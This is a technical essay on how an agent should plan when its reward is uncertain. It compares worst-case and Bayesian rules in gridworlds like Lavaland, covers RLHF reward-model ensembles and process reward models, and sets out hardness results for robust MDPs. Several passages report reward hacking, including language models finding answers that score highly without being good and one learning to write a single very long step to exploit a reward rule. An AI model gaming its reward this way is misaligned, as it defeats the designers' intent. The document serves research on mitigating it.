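Another Bayesian approach leaves the probabilities unchanged, applies a concave utility function to the agent's total reward, and maximises the average utility. With u(x) = −exp(−2x) and even odds, crossing has a certainty equivalent of −2.05, so the robot goes around. The objective is still an average, so the plan is dynamically consistent as long as the robot takes into account what it has already earned under each hypothesis.

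Utility of the total treats a known chance and an unknown reward alike, whereas smooth ambiguity aversion averages over chance within each hypothesis before it applies the concave function. In the coin example, being bold in both rooms gives an even chance of 1 or 0 under either hypothesis, which is worth 0.28 to this robot, so it plans to play safe for 0.4 and does. It never relied on room B to offset room A, so it has no plan to abandon, but it gives up the same 0.1 of expected reward as a robot that uses the hull.

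### Whether the weights may depend on the task

Suppose the rewards already measure how much each outcome matters, so no further utility function is needed. Because swapping the maximum and minimum doesn't change the value, any plan a maxmin agent makes at the start is also optimal for an expected-reward agent with some fixed weights on the hypotheses. Apart from ties, someone who watched the agent complete one task couldn't tell which kind of agent it was.

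The disagreement appears when there is a second task. Suppose the robot can also clear the unknown terrain away, which earns 2 if the terrain is harmful and loses 2 if it is valuable, while leaving it alone earns 0. Taking each task separately, a maxmin robot goes around the terrain and leaves it alone. Going around is best on average only if q is at least 0.6, and leaving the terrain alone is best only if q is at most 0.5, so no single probability supports both choices. An expected-reward robot avoids the terrain but destroys it if q is high, and preserves the terrain but crosses it if q is low. Many people would want a robot to neither cross nor clear the terrain until it knows more.

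Nehring argues that this kind of dependence on the task can be rational. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many gods, each of whom rewards only his own followers. Compared with a secular life, following a faith gains 19 if its god exists and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth doing if that god's probability is above 5%. But with more than 20 equally credible faiths, their gods cannot all have a probability above 5%. Picking one faith would mean treating its god as more probable than the others for no reason, so Nehring recommends the secular life. The argument would not apply if a government permitted only one faith, even though the evidence about the gods would be the same.

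Nehring also shows that a completely ignorant agent can't act on a single prior if it treats its options even-handedly. Suppose an unseen card is red, blue or green. If the agent has to bet on red or blue, it has no reason to favour either, so it tosses a coin, which is best only if the two are equally probable. He holds that it should also toss a coin between red and "blue or green", because under complete ignorance the number of colours on one side depends only on how the options are described. Red would then have to be as probable as blue and green together, so green would have a probability of 0, and by the same reasoning so would red and blue.

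This doesn't justify maxmin. Nehring thinks that putting all the weight on the worst prior is also one-sided, and he proposes another rule, though he expects it to prove too simple. Under each hypothesis, the rule scores a plan by where its result falls between the worst and best results of any undominated plan. It then picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. Under this rule, the garden robot would mow half the time. In the coin example, the rule selects being bold in both rooms, which scores 0.6 under either hypothesis. But a robot that applies the rule afresh in room A picks bold or safe with equal probability. If it does this in both rooms, its expected return before the coin toss is 0.45 instead of 0.5. So the reversal can return even without maxmin if the weights are allowed to depend on the options.

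The strongest argument for fixed weights comes from putting the two terrain tasks together. Suppose one robot does both, and clears the terrain only after it has reached the goal:

| Choices | Terrain valuable | Terrain harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, then leave it | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| Cross, then clear it | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Go around, then leave it | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Go around, then clear it | −2.8 | 1.2 |

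The robot that is cautious in each task separately gets a total reward of −0.8, whereas crossing and then clearing would have given it −0.4 under either hypothesis. An expected-reward robot with one fixed q strictly between 0 and 1 never makes such a dominated pair of choices, because its expected total reward is the sum of its expected rewards in the two tasks.

A maxmin planner can also avoid the loss by solving the two tasks as one problem, in which case it crosses and clears. Its choices then depend on which tasks the designer includes in the problem, and she rarely knows every task that will involve the same unknown reward. A Bayesian planner avoids this dependence but needs a value for q, and Gilboa and colleagues object that the designer may have no good reason to choose one value over another.

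## What a state-by-state worst case costs and what it protects against

A designer who cannot defend one value of q may still want the robot to plan for a bad case. She can have it plan against the single hypothesis that is worst for the whole task, or against a separate worst hypothesis in every state, as the robust Bellman recursion does. Using separate worst cases amounts to planning with the hull, and in the coin example it lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.4. Yet in an early experiment on uncertain rewards, a planner with separate worst cases did better than one with a single worst case.

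### Inverse reward design in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran that experiment in 2017 in a gridworld they named Lavaland. A robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer writes a reward function for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which she forgot to account for.

The reward is linear. Each cell has features φ, such as "this is grass", and each reward hypothesis is a list of weights w on those features. The designer chooses her written weights w̃ with a probability that rises with the true value of the behaviour they produce in training:

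P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the total of each feature that the robot expects to collect on the training map when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written. The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava cancels and keeps its prior. Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling a few alternative reward functions or treating the training behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

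Another version of Lavaland tests reward hacking. Two sensors report the terrain and always agree in training, but one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The written reward determines only the sum of the two sensors' weights, so the robot cannot tell which sensor matters. A cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors agree on.

In two harder versions, the robot has no lava indicator and instead sees 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer either fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the terrains she knows or trains a classifier and rewards its output. Robots that planned cautiously with the posterior entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target.

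### One worst case or one at each step

The cautious robot draws a set of weights w_i from the posterior and plans a trajectory ξ, which is a sequence of states s_t. An appendix describes two ways to do this. One takes a single worst case over the whole trajectory:

choose ξ to maximise min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

The other takes a worst case at every time step:

choose ξ to maximise Σ_t min_i w_i·φ(s_t)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the time-step version more conservative because the worst-case weights can change from one step to the next. Its worst-case reward for a route is never higher than the whole-trajectory version's.

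To choose a planner for its main experiment, *Inverse Reward Design* compared taking the minimum at each step with taking it over the whole trajectory on the simpler versions of Lavaland. This choice made the biggest difference of anything varied, and taking the minimum at each step was "substantially more robust".

They suggest that this comes from using a sample instead of the full posterior. The time-step planner needs a sampled hypothesis that is bad for each type of cell, and these can be different hypotheses, while the whole-trajectory planner needs a single sampled hypothesis that is bad for every type at once.

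The two routes from the previous section show how a sample can miss such a hypothesis. The direct route has two steps on unknown terrain and two on familiar ground, and the detour has eight steps on familiar ground. Suppose the robot has drawn only two samples:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | One worst case | Worst case at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step on unknown terrain | −3.5 | 1 | | −3.5 |
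| Reward per step on familiar ground | −0.1 | −1 | | −1 |
| Direct route | −7.2 | 0 | −7.2 | −9 |
| Detour | −0.8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The whole-trajectory planner crosses the unknown terrain because the only sample that makes it harmful also gives familiar ground a small penalty. The time-step planner combines the −3.5 weight for unknown terrain from that sample with the −1 weight for familiar ground from the other, so it takes the detour. If a third sample had contained both weights, both planners would have taken the detour. If the designer knows of no connection between the two weights, that combination belongs in the posterior and is missing only because the sample is small.

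Gaps like this become common as the number of unknown weights grows. Suppose there are five weights, and each sample independently makes each weight bad with probability 1/2. With ten samples, the probability that every weight is bad in at least one sample is 99.5%. The probability that at least one sample makes all five bad is only 27%, and raising it to 99.5% would take about 170 samples.

Taking the hull of the sample may bring the set closer to the true posterior in Lavaland, but it moves the set further away in the coin example, because sampling would never produce a hypothesis in which acting boldly is wrong in both rooms.

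The sampling explanation is a hypothesis, and the comparison did not vary the number of samples. Lavaland also favours the more cautious planner. The main experiment measures the share of runs that enter lava, on the reasoning that a conservative robot should avoid cells it has never seen. This captures protection but not lost reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

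The map also has no hedge for a time-step planner to miss, because it has only one kind of misleading cell. In the reward-hacking version, the weights on the two sensors are coupled, since only their sum is known. If some cells looked like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second, and others looked the opposite way, a robot could visit one of each and earn the same total whichever sensor mattered. A whole-trajectory planner would find this hedge, but a time-step planner would not.

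### Rewards need a reference point

Both planners also depend on the zero point of each hypothesis's reward scale. When every plan has the same length, adding a constant to all rewards under one hypothesis does not change which plan is best under that hypothesis, or which plan an expected-reward planner chooses. It can change a maxmin planner's choice, because that planner compares returns across hypotheses and the constant can change which hypothesis gives the lowest return.

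A single choice on the garden's lawn shows the effect. The table gives the rewards under hypotheses 1 and 2:

| What counts as zero | Mow | Trim | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original scale | 5 and 0 | 2 and 2 | Trim |
| Trimming | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 | Trim |
| Mowing | 0 and 0 | −3 and 2 | Mow |

In every row, mowing is better than trimming by 3 under hypothesis 1 and worse by 2 under hypothesis 2, so the three rows describe the same preferences. But the robot changes its choice when mowing is used as the zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an option with all its features at zero always wins unless another option is better under every hypothesis. They consider this clearly undesirable, since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary.

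Their remedy is to measure rewards relative to something, and they tried three reference points:

- If the initial state has a value of zero under every hypothesis, a robot that is very uncertain tends to stay where it is.
- If the average features from the training map have a value of zero, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have collected in training.
- The robot can also subtract a measure of how much reward each hypothesis makes available over all trajectories. It then prefers trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

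The training features worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. Brown and colleagues use the demonstrator's return as the reference point.

The problem also arises in language-model training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices between answers. It uses an ensemble of models trained on different parts of the data, each of which implies its own reward function. Before taking the minimum across the ensemble, the method subtracts from each reward function its average on answers that the model did not train on, so that zero represents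 a typical answer in the data for every model. Each answer receives only one reward, so there is no choice to make between one worst case and many.

### Caution while the agent is still learning

A designer can also reduce the uncertainty by letting the agent ask questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer repeatedly chooses between a few reward functions, and the agent updates its posterior after each answer. The agent plans with the mean reward and cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

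Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, asks the questions about batches of environments the agent encounters in deployment, so new features can appear. Until the answers determine the reward, a cautious planner controls the robot on a 12 × 12 grid. In each state, it samples weights from the posterior and replaces the reward with either the lowest sampled value or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Liampas tried minimums over 10 and 100 samples and variance coefficients of 1 and 100.

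The variance penalty with a coefficient of 1 did best. It consistently chose actions with less uncertain rewards than an expected-reward planner did, but it earned much less while the posterior was still wide. The gap in earnings closed abruptly once the agent was nearly sure of the reward, which was also when the expected-reward planner became optimal. When new features kept appearing, the variance of the cautious planner's reward was initially about half the expected-reward planner's.

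Liampas calls the main failure "blindness to success". A planner that puts too much weight on certainty may ignore its goal and stay in states it considers safe. In sample runs, the planner with a coefficient of 100 and the planner that used the minimum over 100 samples both stayed close to the start. Adding samples can lower a minimum but never raise it, so a larger sample makes the planner more cautious even when the designer has learned nothing new.

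These results are nearly the reverse of Lavaland's. Liampas measures lost reward and the agent's own uncertainty, but no disaster that caution could have prevented. A simulated designer who knows the true reward answers the questions, and none of the planners takes a single worst case over the whole trajectory. The study therefore shows that caution in each state can lose a lot of reward, but not whether a single worst case would have lost less.

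Penalising variance state by state can also penalise uncertainty that cancels out over the whole plan. In the corridor with even odds, acting boldly has a mean reward of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in each room. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it scores 0.25 and playing safe scores 0.4, so the robot plays safe in both rooms. But acting boldly in both rooms earns exactly 1 under either hypothesis, so the total has zero variance and the plan should score 1.

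A variance penalty in each state can also be too small. Suppose a route crosses ten cells of terrain that are all worth +1 or all worth −1, with equal probability. Each cell has a variance of 1, so the route's penalty is 10 times the coefficient, but the route's total is +10 or −10 and has a variance of 100. Taking the minimum in each state can be too pessimistic about a route, but it never values the route above its worst total under the sampled hypotheses.

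### Three penalties and a hundred visits

Gadot and colleagues make the cost of separate worst cases easier to calculate. They start from a best guess r₀ and work out how far each kind of set lowers the guaranteed return of a policy. In the table, d(s) is the total occupancy of state s, and ‖π_s‖_q is the norm of the policy's action probabilities there:

| Limit on the reward error | Loss in the guarantee | What it measures |
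|---|---|---|
| A separate limit for each state-action pair | Σ d(s,a) α(s,a) | Average radius |
| A separate limit for each state | Σ d(s) α_s ‖π_s‖_q | Policy entropy |
| One limit for the whole reward function | α ‖d‖_q | Visitation norm |

With a separate limit on reward error for each state-action pair, the agent prefers pairs whose rewards it knows well. With a limit for each state, it also gains by randomising between actions within a state, since that lowers ‖π_s‖_q. With a single overall limit, it gains by spreading its visits over all states and actions.

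Suppose a policy visits 100 state-action pairs once each and every radius is α, measured with the Euclidean norm. Separate limits for each pair let every reward fall by α, so the guarantee falls by 100α. With a single limit shared by all the pairs, the guarantee falls by 10α, because the visitation norm is √100 = 10. The opponent reaches this limit by lowering each reward by α/10, since 100 × (α/10)² = α². In general, visiting n pairs once each lowers the guarantee by nα with separate limits and by √n · α with a shared one.

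An agent with a lower guarantee does not necessarily earn less. When every pair has the same radius, separate limits do not change its choices. The agent gives up reward only when the penalty changes the ranking of policies, as in the coin example.

### A test with correlated reward errors

Gadot and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether these penalties lead to different behaviour. They generated random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions, and gave the agent the transition probabilities and r₀. They trained one policy with a single Euclidean limit on the whole reward function and another with a separate limit of the same size in each state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a Gaussian centred on r₀ and averaged the worst 5% of each policy's returns. The reward errors were correlated across states, and the agent did not know the correlations.

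In tests over a range of radii, the policy trained with a single overall limit did better in the worst cases, and its results depended less on choosing the right radius. The rectangular set in these tests is exactly the hull of the coupled set, because an error that is limited overall can fall entirely on any one state.

The evidence is modest. The problems are tiny, and Gadot and colleagues list a single random seed for them. They also train both policies by gradient steps, so some of the difference could come from the training rather than the uncertainty sets.

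Their experiments with the car and the walking robot support planning cautiously with a coupled set, but not preferring that set to its rectangular hull, because neither of the competing agents plans with a rectangular set.

### Equal radius is not equal coverage

Giving both sets the same radius also favours the coupled one in the calculation of 10α against 100α. A designer who allows an error of α on each reward and one who allows an error of α on the whole reward function have different levels of caution. In Gadot and colleagues' illustration, the rectangular set covers the true uncertainty at a smaller radius, but quickly becomes much too large as the radius grows. The coupled set needs a larger radius to cover the true uncertainty but stays less conservative.

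The comparison is fairer if each designer uses a radius just large enough to cover the true rewards. The result then depends on how the errors are related. Suppose first that one mistaken weight makes the reward too high by e at all 100 pairs. Separate limits need a radius of e, which gives a worst-case loss of 100e. The Euclidean norm of the whole error is 10e, so the shared limit needs a radius of 10e. Its worst-case loss is also 100e, so it has no advantage here. With a radius of only e, it would bound the loss at 10e, when the true loss is 100e.

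Suppose instead that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. To cover all 100 errors with 95% probability, separate limits need a radius of about 3.5σ and a shared limit needs one of about 11.2σ:

| Reward errors | Loss with separate limits | Loss with a shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same error e everywhere | 100e | 100e |
| Independent errors | 350σ | 112σ |

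The advantage of the coupled set falls from a factor of ten to about three. Both guarantees are also far too pessimistic for this plan, because independent errors largely cancel in the total. The average total error in the worst 5% of cases is about 21σ.

Taking the worst case separately at each state therefore needlessly gives up the most reward when errors offset each other, and none when a single mistake lowers every reward on the route. Errors offset each other when the possible reward functions differ on which of two rooms is the good one. Forgotten lava is a single mistake, because all lava cells share one weight and are bad together.

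### Protection when every hypothesis is wrong

So far we have assumed that the true reward is one of the hypotheses or lies within the allowed distance of r₀. Researchers who study language models often assume that neither is true. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may find answers that score highly without being good. Developers can treat several reward models that disagree as reward hypotheses, and they often use the lowest score among them.

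*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains the appeal of taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. If at least one model does not overestimate the true reward, neither does the lowest score. The paper describes the agent as choosing the lowest reward "at every step", but in its setup the reward model scores only the final token, the last piece of text the language model produces. With only one reward to minimise, a worst case at each step is the same as a worst case for the whole answer.

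The whole-answer minimum and the step-by-step minimum can differ when several steps earn rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two steps are 0.5 each. One model scores them 0.4 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.4. Both models put the total at 1.3, so the whole-answer minimum is 1.3, which is above the true total of 1. Taking the minimum at each step gives 0.8, which is a valid lower bound. The step-by-step bound holds as long as some model at each step does not overestimate the reward, and it can be a different model each time, whereas the whole-answer bound needs a single model that does not overestimate the total.

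The best argument for taking the worst case separately in each state is that it can protect the agent when the true reward function is outside the original set, provided that the models make their mistakes in different places. A designer whose hypotheses are a few trained networks may well want this protection, though she has no use for it if she trusts that one of them is correct.

Neither minimum helps when every model makes the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that combining reward models conservatively can substantially reduce exploitation of the reward, but that even in diverse ensembles all members share some failures. Estimating that shared risk requires information from outside the ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the minimum did worse than the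 plain average when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar.

Hahami and colleagues derive the usual ways of combining scores from one formula:

effective reward = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

This is the certainty equivalent under an exponential φ, with θ = 1/β. It approaches the average when β is very large and the minimum when β is near zero. The average minus the variance divided by 2β approximates it, and is exact when the scores are Gaussian. If eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the formula gives 0.16 at β = 0.1, while the approximation gives −0.09, lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution.

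### Pessimism at each step of a chain of reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a language model's solution, usually by estimating the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. With these models, the choice between one worst case and many arises again in language-model research. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports that little was known about using uncertainty estimates in multi-step reward modelling.

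*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains the reward model to attach a reliability to each step score. Using this model to pick the best of several solutions raised accuracy by 3.37 points on average for one of the four models tested. Knowing which step scores to trust can therefore help, but this does not show that a system should assume the worst at each step.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, come closest to a worst case at each step. They found that process reward models tend to score steps too highly when a weaker language model continues the solution than the one that produced the training labels. Their method treats the members of an ensemble as reward hypotheses. At each step it weights them by their estimated reliability and then shifts the weights towards lower scores:

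new weight on member m ∝ reliability weight × exp(−score of m / β₂)

The step's reward is the average score under the new weights. This method reportedly gives more accurate estimates and selects better solutions on benchmarks that combine images and text.

The method computes new weights at every step, so it can give less weight to a different member each time. Suppose two equally reliable members score a two-step solution, one giving 0.9 then 0.3 and the other 0.3 then 0.9. With β₂ = 0.3, each step gets a reward of 0.37. Both members average 0.6 over the solution, so a single shift in weights for the whole solution would leave its score at 0.6. The lower score is probably better if each member has detected a different real error, but if the disagreement is noise, the method penalises long solutions for it.

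How much this matters also depends on how a system uses the scores. Each score is a new estimate of the same final outcome, so pessimism accumulates if the system adds or averages the scores, but not if it uses only the last one.

*Stop Summation* (2025) scores a solution by the minimum of its step rewards instead of their sum. It uses a single reward model, so the minimum does not address uncertainty about which reward model is right. During training, one way of comparing step rewards penalised solutions with more steps, and the language model learned to write a single very long step. A penalty for uncertainty at every step could create the same incentive.

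*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses an ensemble of transition models in a task with a simulated four-legged robot, where one bad state ends the episode. Updating the plan with the lowest prediction in the ensemble made the robot much more stable and raised its return. The uncertainty is about transitions, not rewards, but pessimism suits the task because later success cannot make up for a fall. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that training a language model more conservatively on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns online. Conservatism in that paper means staying close to a reference model, so the result is not direct evidence against taking a separate worst case in each state, but it weakens the assumption that more caution is always safer.

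### An experiment that would settle the question

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a separate worst case in each state protects better than one worst case for the whole task, and Gadot and colleagues found that it protects worse. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. The first plans with samples from a posterior and measures contact with lava, while the second uses a ball around a best guess and measures return. A test could explain the disagreement by giving the same sampled hypotheses and the same reference point to three planners: one that maximizes expected reward, one with a single worst case for the whole task, and one with a worst case in each state.

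In a gridworld with a few thousand states, a linear program can find the best plan with one worst case exactly, so differences in training would not blur the result. The experimenter would then vary three things:

- The number of samples, from ten to several thousand.
- The relation between reward errors in different states, from offsetting through independent to shared.
- Whether the true reward comes from the posterior or from outside it, for example from a terrain with no feature of its own.

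Experimenters should run each cautious planner at several levels of caution, for instance by ignoring the most extreme samples or blending the worst case with the average. They could then plot average return against the return in the worst 5% of cases and compare the two curves. This would avoid the problem of equal radii and count against a planner both the pots of gold it avoids and the lava it enters.

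If the sampling explanation is right, the planner with one worst case should catch up in Lavaland as the number of samples grows. If it still enters more lava than the planner with separate worst cases, even with thousands of samples, and does so only when the true reward lies outside the posterior, then separate worst cases protect against hypotheses the designer left out. The coupled set's lead in the Gaussian test should shrink as the errors become more alike, and nearly vanish when a single mistaken weight causes all of them.

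## When the best policy needs memory or chance, and when it is hard to compute

A designer might accept the loss from using separate worst cases if planning with the original coupled set were impractical. Researchers often describe it as impractical, saying that the best policy may depend on the agent's whole history and that finding it is intractable. Both claims come from work on uncertain transition probabilities. Gadot and colleagues credit the claim about history to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), who look for the policy with the best worst case over a confidence region for the unknown model.

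For a coupled set of reward functions, a linear program can still find a best policy that uses only the current state, provided that the agent knows the transitions, never observes a reward, may randomise, and judges plans by their expected return. If any one of these conditions fails, memory can help, and the computation often becomes hard.

### Randomising in a loop

Suppose a robot stays in one state forever and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left gives a reward of 1 at each step under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. Going right gives 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2.

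| Policy | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each step gives a reward of 1 under exactly one hypothesis, so the two returns always add up to 10 and no policy can guarantee more than 5. Flipping the coin reaches this limit without memory. A robot that alternates has to remember its last action and still falls slightly short, because the first step counts for more than the second.

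The robot doesn't need the coin if it uses memory better. It keeps a running total of discounted reward under each hypothesis and always takes the action that is rewarded under the hypothesis with the lower total. It goes left, right, right, left, right, left, left and so on. After each step, the gap between the totals is at most the discounted weight of that step, so the gap shrinks to zero and both totals approach 5.

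This works when the discount factor is at least ½. If it is 0.4, the first step is worth 1 and all later steps together are worth 0.67. A robot that never randomises can guarantee at most 0.67, while flipping the coin guarantees 0.83.

### When memory helps

Under the four conditions above, a policy with memory does no better than a stationary policy that may randomize, because every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. This argument requires the transitions to be known.

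Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads straight back to the hall, but the robot does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot without memory does best by picking a door at random each time, for an expected return of 8.18. A robot with memory picks at random once and, if it comes back to the hall, takes the other door. Its expected return is 8.55, whichever door is the right one.

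The occupancy measure now depends on which hypothesis is true. If the left door is correct, the remembering robot has the same occupancy measure as a memoryless robot that goes left about 66% of the time, and if the right door is correct, it matches one that goes right about 66% of the time. No single memoryless policy matches it in both cases.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study agents that care only about their long-run average reward. They prove that, whatever the shape of the set of transition models, a learning policy has the best possible worst case if its total shortfall, compared with the best average it could have earned by knowing the true model, grows more slowly than time. Such policies exist if, roughly, no early mistake can trap the agent for good. Wang and Si also construct a case that violates this condition, in which every policy's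 shortfall grows in proportion to time.

Learning lowers the agent's reward early on, because the agent has to keep exploring. Wang and Si therefore combine it with a cautious policy. The agent follows the best policy for the worst-case model while running a statistical test on what it observes, and it switches to learning only if the test rejects that model. It repeats this procedure over increasingly long periods. This keeps its expected shortfall against the guaranteed average bounded at all times.

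A robot that never sees a reward cannot use any of this. In the loop, it would average a reward of 1 per step if it knew the true hypothesis, but it can guarantee an average of only ½, however long it runs.

If the robot in the loop does see its rewards, memory helps a lot. The robot can choose its first action by a coin toss, see whether that action is rewarded, and from then on take the rewarded action. Its expected return is 10 if the first guess is right and 9 if it is wrong, so it guarantees 9.5 instead of 5. Observed rewards cause the same difficulty as uncertain transitions, because a designer can include the last reward in the next state, whose probability then depends on the hypothesis.

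Memory also helps if the designer cares about the reward the robot collects instead of its expected return. Suppose she wants to maximise the probability of collecting at least 2 in total. The robot enters a workshop by the front or the back door with equal probability, having already earned 1 if it came by the front and 0 if by the back. In the workshop it can take a sure 1 or an even chance of 2 or 0. A robot that does not remember its door succeeds half the time whatever it does. A robot that remembers can take the sure 1 after the front door and gamble after the back door, which succeeds three quarters of the time. This example needs only one reward hypothesis, and the robot does not have to observe any reward, because it can infer what it has earned from the door it used.

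Finally, the designer may forbid randomising, perhaps because she wants the robot to do the same thing in the same situation every time she tests it. In the loop, a robot that can neither randomise nor use memory can guarantee only 0, but memory alone brings the guarantee back to 5.

### Splitting a list of numbers in half

Forbidding randomisation can also make the best plan hard to compute. The partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. It is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly for every list would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

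A list a₁, …, aₙ becomes a planning problem if the robot walks through a corridor of n rooms, with no discounting. In room i, going left gives a reward of aᵢ under hypothesis 1 and nothing under hypothesis 2, while going right gives aᵢ under hypothesis 2 and nothing under hypothesis 1. Either way the robot moves on to the next room.

A robot that does not randomise adds each number to one of the two returns. The returns add up to the list's total, so the guarantee reaches half that total exactly when the robot splits the list evenly. Computing the best guarantee therefore solves the partition problem. Memory does not help, because the robot visits each room once and learns nothing on the way.

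The numbers 4, 3 and 3 can't be split evenly, so the most the robot can guarantee without randomising is 4. If it goes left in the first room, right in the second, and left with probability 1/3 in the third, it earns 5 on average under either hypothesis. Solving the linear program gives this policy immediately.

This construction adapts a proof from Li (2025), *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. "Static" means that an opponent picks one model before the task begins and cannot change it. In Li's version, the agent knows the rewards but not which of two transition models is true, so an action leads to a state with a penalty under one model and to a state without one under the other.

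The corridor problem is only fairly mildly hard. If the numbers are not too large, a computer can solve it by going through the rooms and listing every running total the robot could have. The number of steps is at most about n times the sum of the numbers. An approximate answer is also easy to find. With two hypotheses, some best randomised plan tosses a coin in at most one room, so replacing that toss with a fixed choice lowers the guarantee by at most the number in that room.

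### Problems that are hard even to approximate

Uncertain transitions cause a more serious difficulty. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a policy close to the best can then be as hard as finding the best one. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

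In their simplest construction, the costs are known and there is one possible transition model per clause. Under a given clause's model:

1. The agent moves from the start to a state for that clause.
2. It chooses one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state.
3. There it answers "true" or "false". An answer that satisfies the clause ends all costs, and the other answer costs 1 at every later step.

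A policy without memory must act the same way in a variable's state whichever clause the agent came from, so its choices describe a single assignment. If some assignment satisfies every clause, one such policy has a cost of 0 under every model. If none does, every such policy has a worst-case cost of at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that bound is 3.6, and the maximum possible cost is 7.3. A method that always found a policy whose worst-case cost was less than 3.6 above the best policy's would therefore solve 3-SAT.

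Their next result applies directly to reward uncertainty. The agent faces a finite set of coupled cost functions. The transition uncertainty is finite and rectangular, and it affects only the move out of the start state. Each cost function belongs to one clause and assigns a higher cost to that clause's state. The worst transition for that cost function therefore leads to that state, which recreates the first construction. Finding a policy within γ²/(2(2 − γ)) of the best is NP-hard. This gap is about 0.37 when γ is 0.9.

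The robust Bellman recursion finds the best policy efficiently when the costs are known and the transition uncertainty is rectangular, and the linear program does so when the transitions are known and the costs form a coupled list. Each method handles only one kind of uncertainty, so a designer with a short list of reward hypotheses can lose her efficient method by adding uncertainty about the transitions from a single state.

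The same construction applies to safety limits. Suppose a robot must keep several costs below a limit, each under its own worst-case transitions. Kitamura and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any memoryless policy can do this.

Li proves hardness for randomised policies with only two transition models, but only for finding an exact optimum. The proof gives each number in the partition problem two decision states. In the first, going left leads to the second state under model 1, going right leads there under model 2, and arriving there incurs a cost equal to the number. In the second state, repeating the action that led there adds a cost of 1. An agent without memory that randomises in the first state will sometimes repeat its action, because it does not remember which one it took. Randomising therefore adds to its cost, and its worst-case cost can equal half the sum of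 the numbers only if they can be split into two groups with equal sums.

### Memory makes these particular problems easy

All three constructions are hard only for agents without memory. An agent that remembers which clause it came from can choose an answer that satisfies that clause, so it does as well as if the whole formula could be satisfied. In Li's problem, an agent with memory learns the true model from where its first action leads, and then avoids every later cost. If it chooses that first action by a coin toss and does the opposite in the second state, its worst-case expected cost is half the first number. A policy without memory has a worst-case expected cost of at least half the sum of the list.

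Even so, memory is not a general solution. Li considers only policies without memory because storing a history-dependent policy can take space that grows exponentially with the length of the task. An agent could instead plan over its beliefs about which model is true, but Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this becomes intractable outside narrow special cases.

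People often cite older hardness results as proving more than they do. As Kitamura and colleagues recount, Wiesemann and colleagues showed that even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard when the set of transition models is general. This does not settle whether finding a good policy is hard when evaluation is easy, as it is with a short list of models. A 2001 result covers only policies that do not randomise. A 2012 paper claims that approximation is hard, but its proof is not publicly available.

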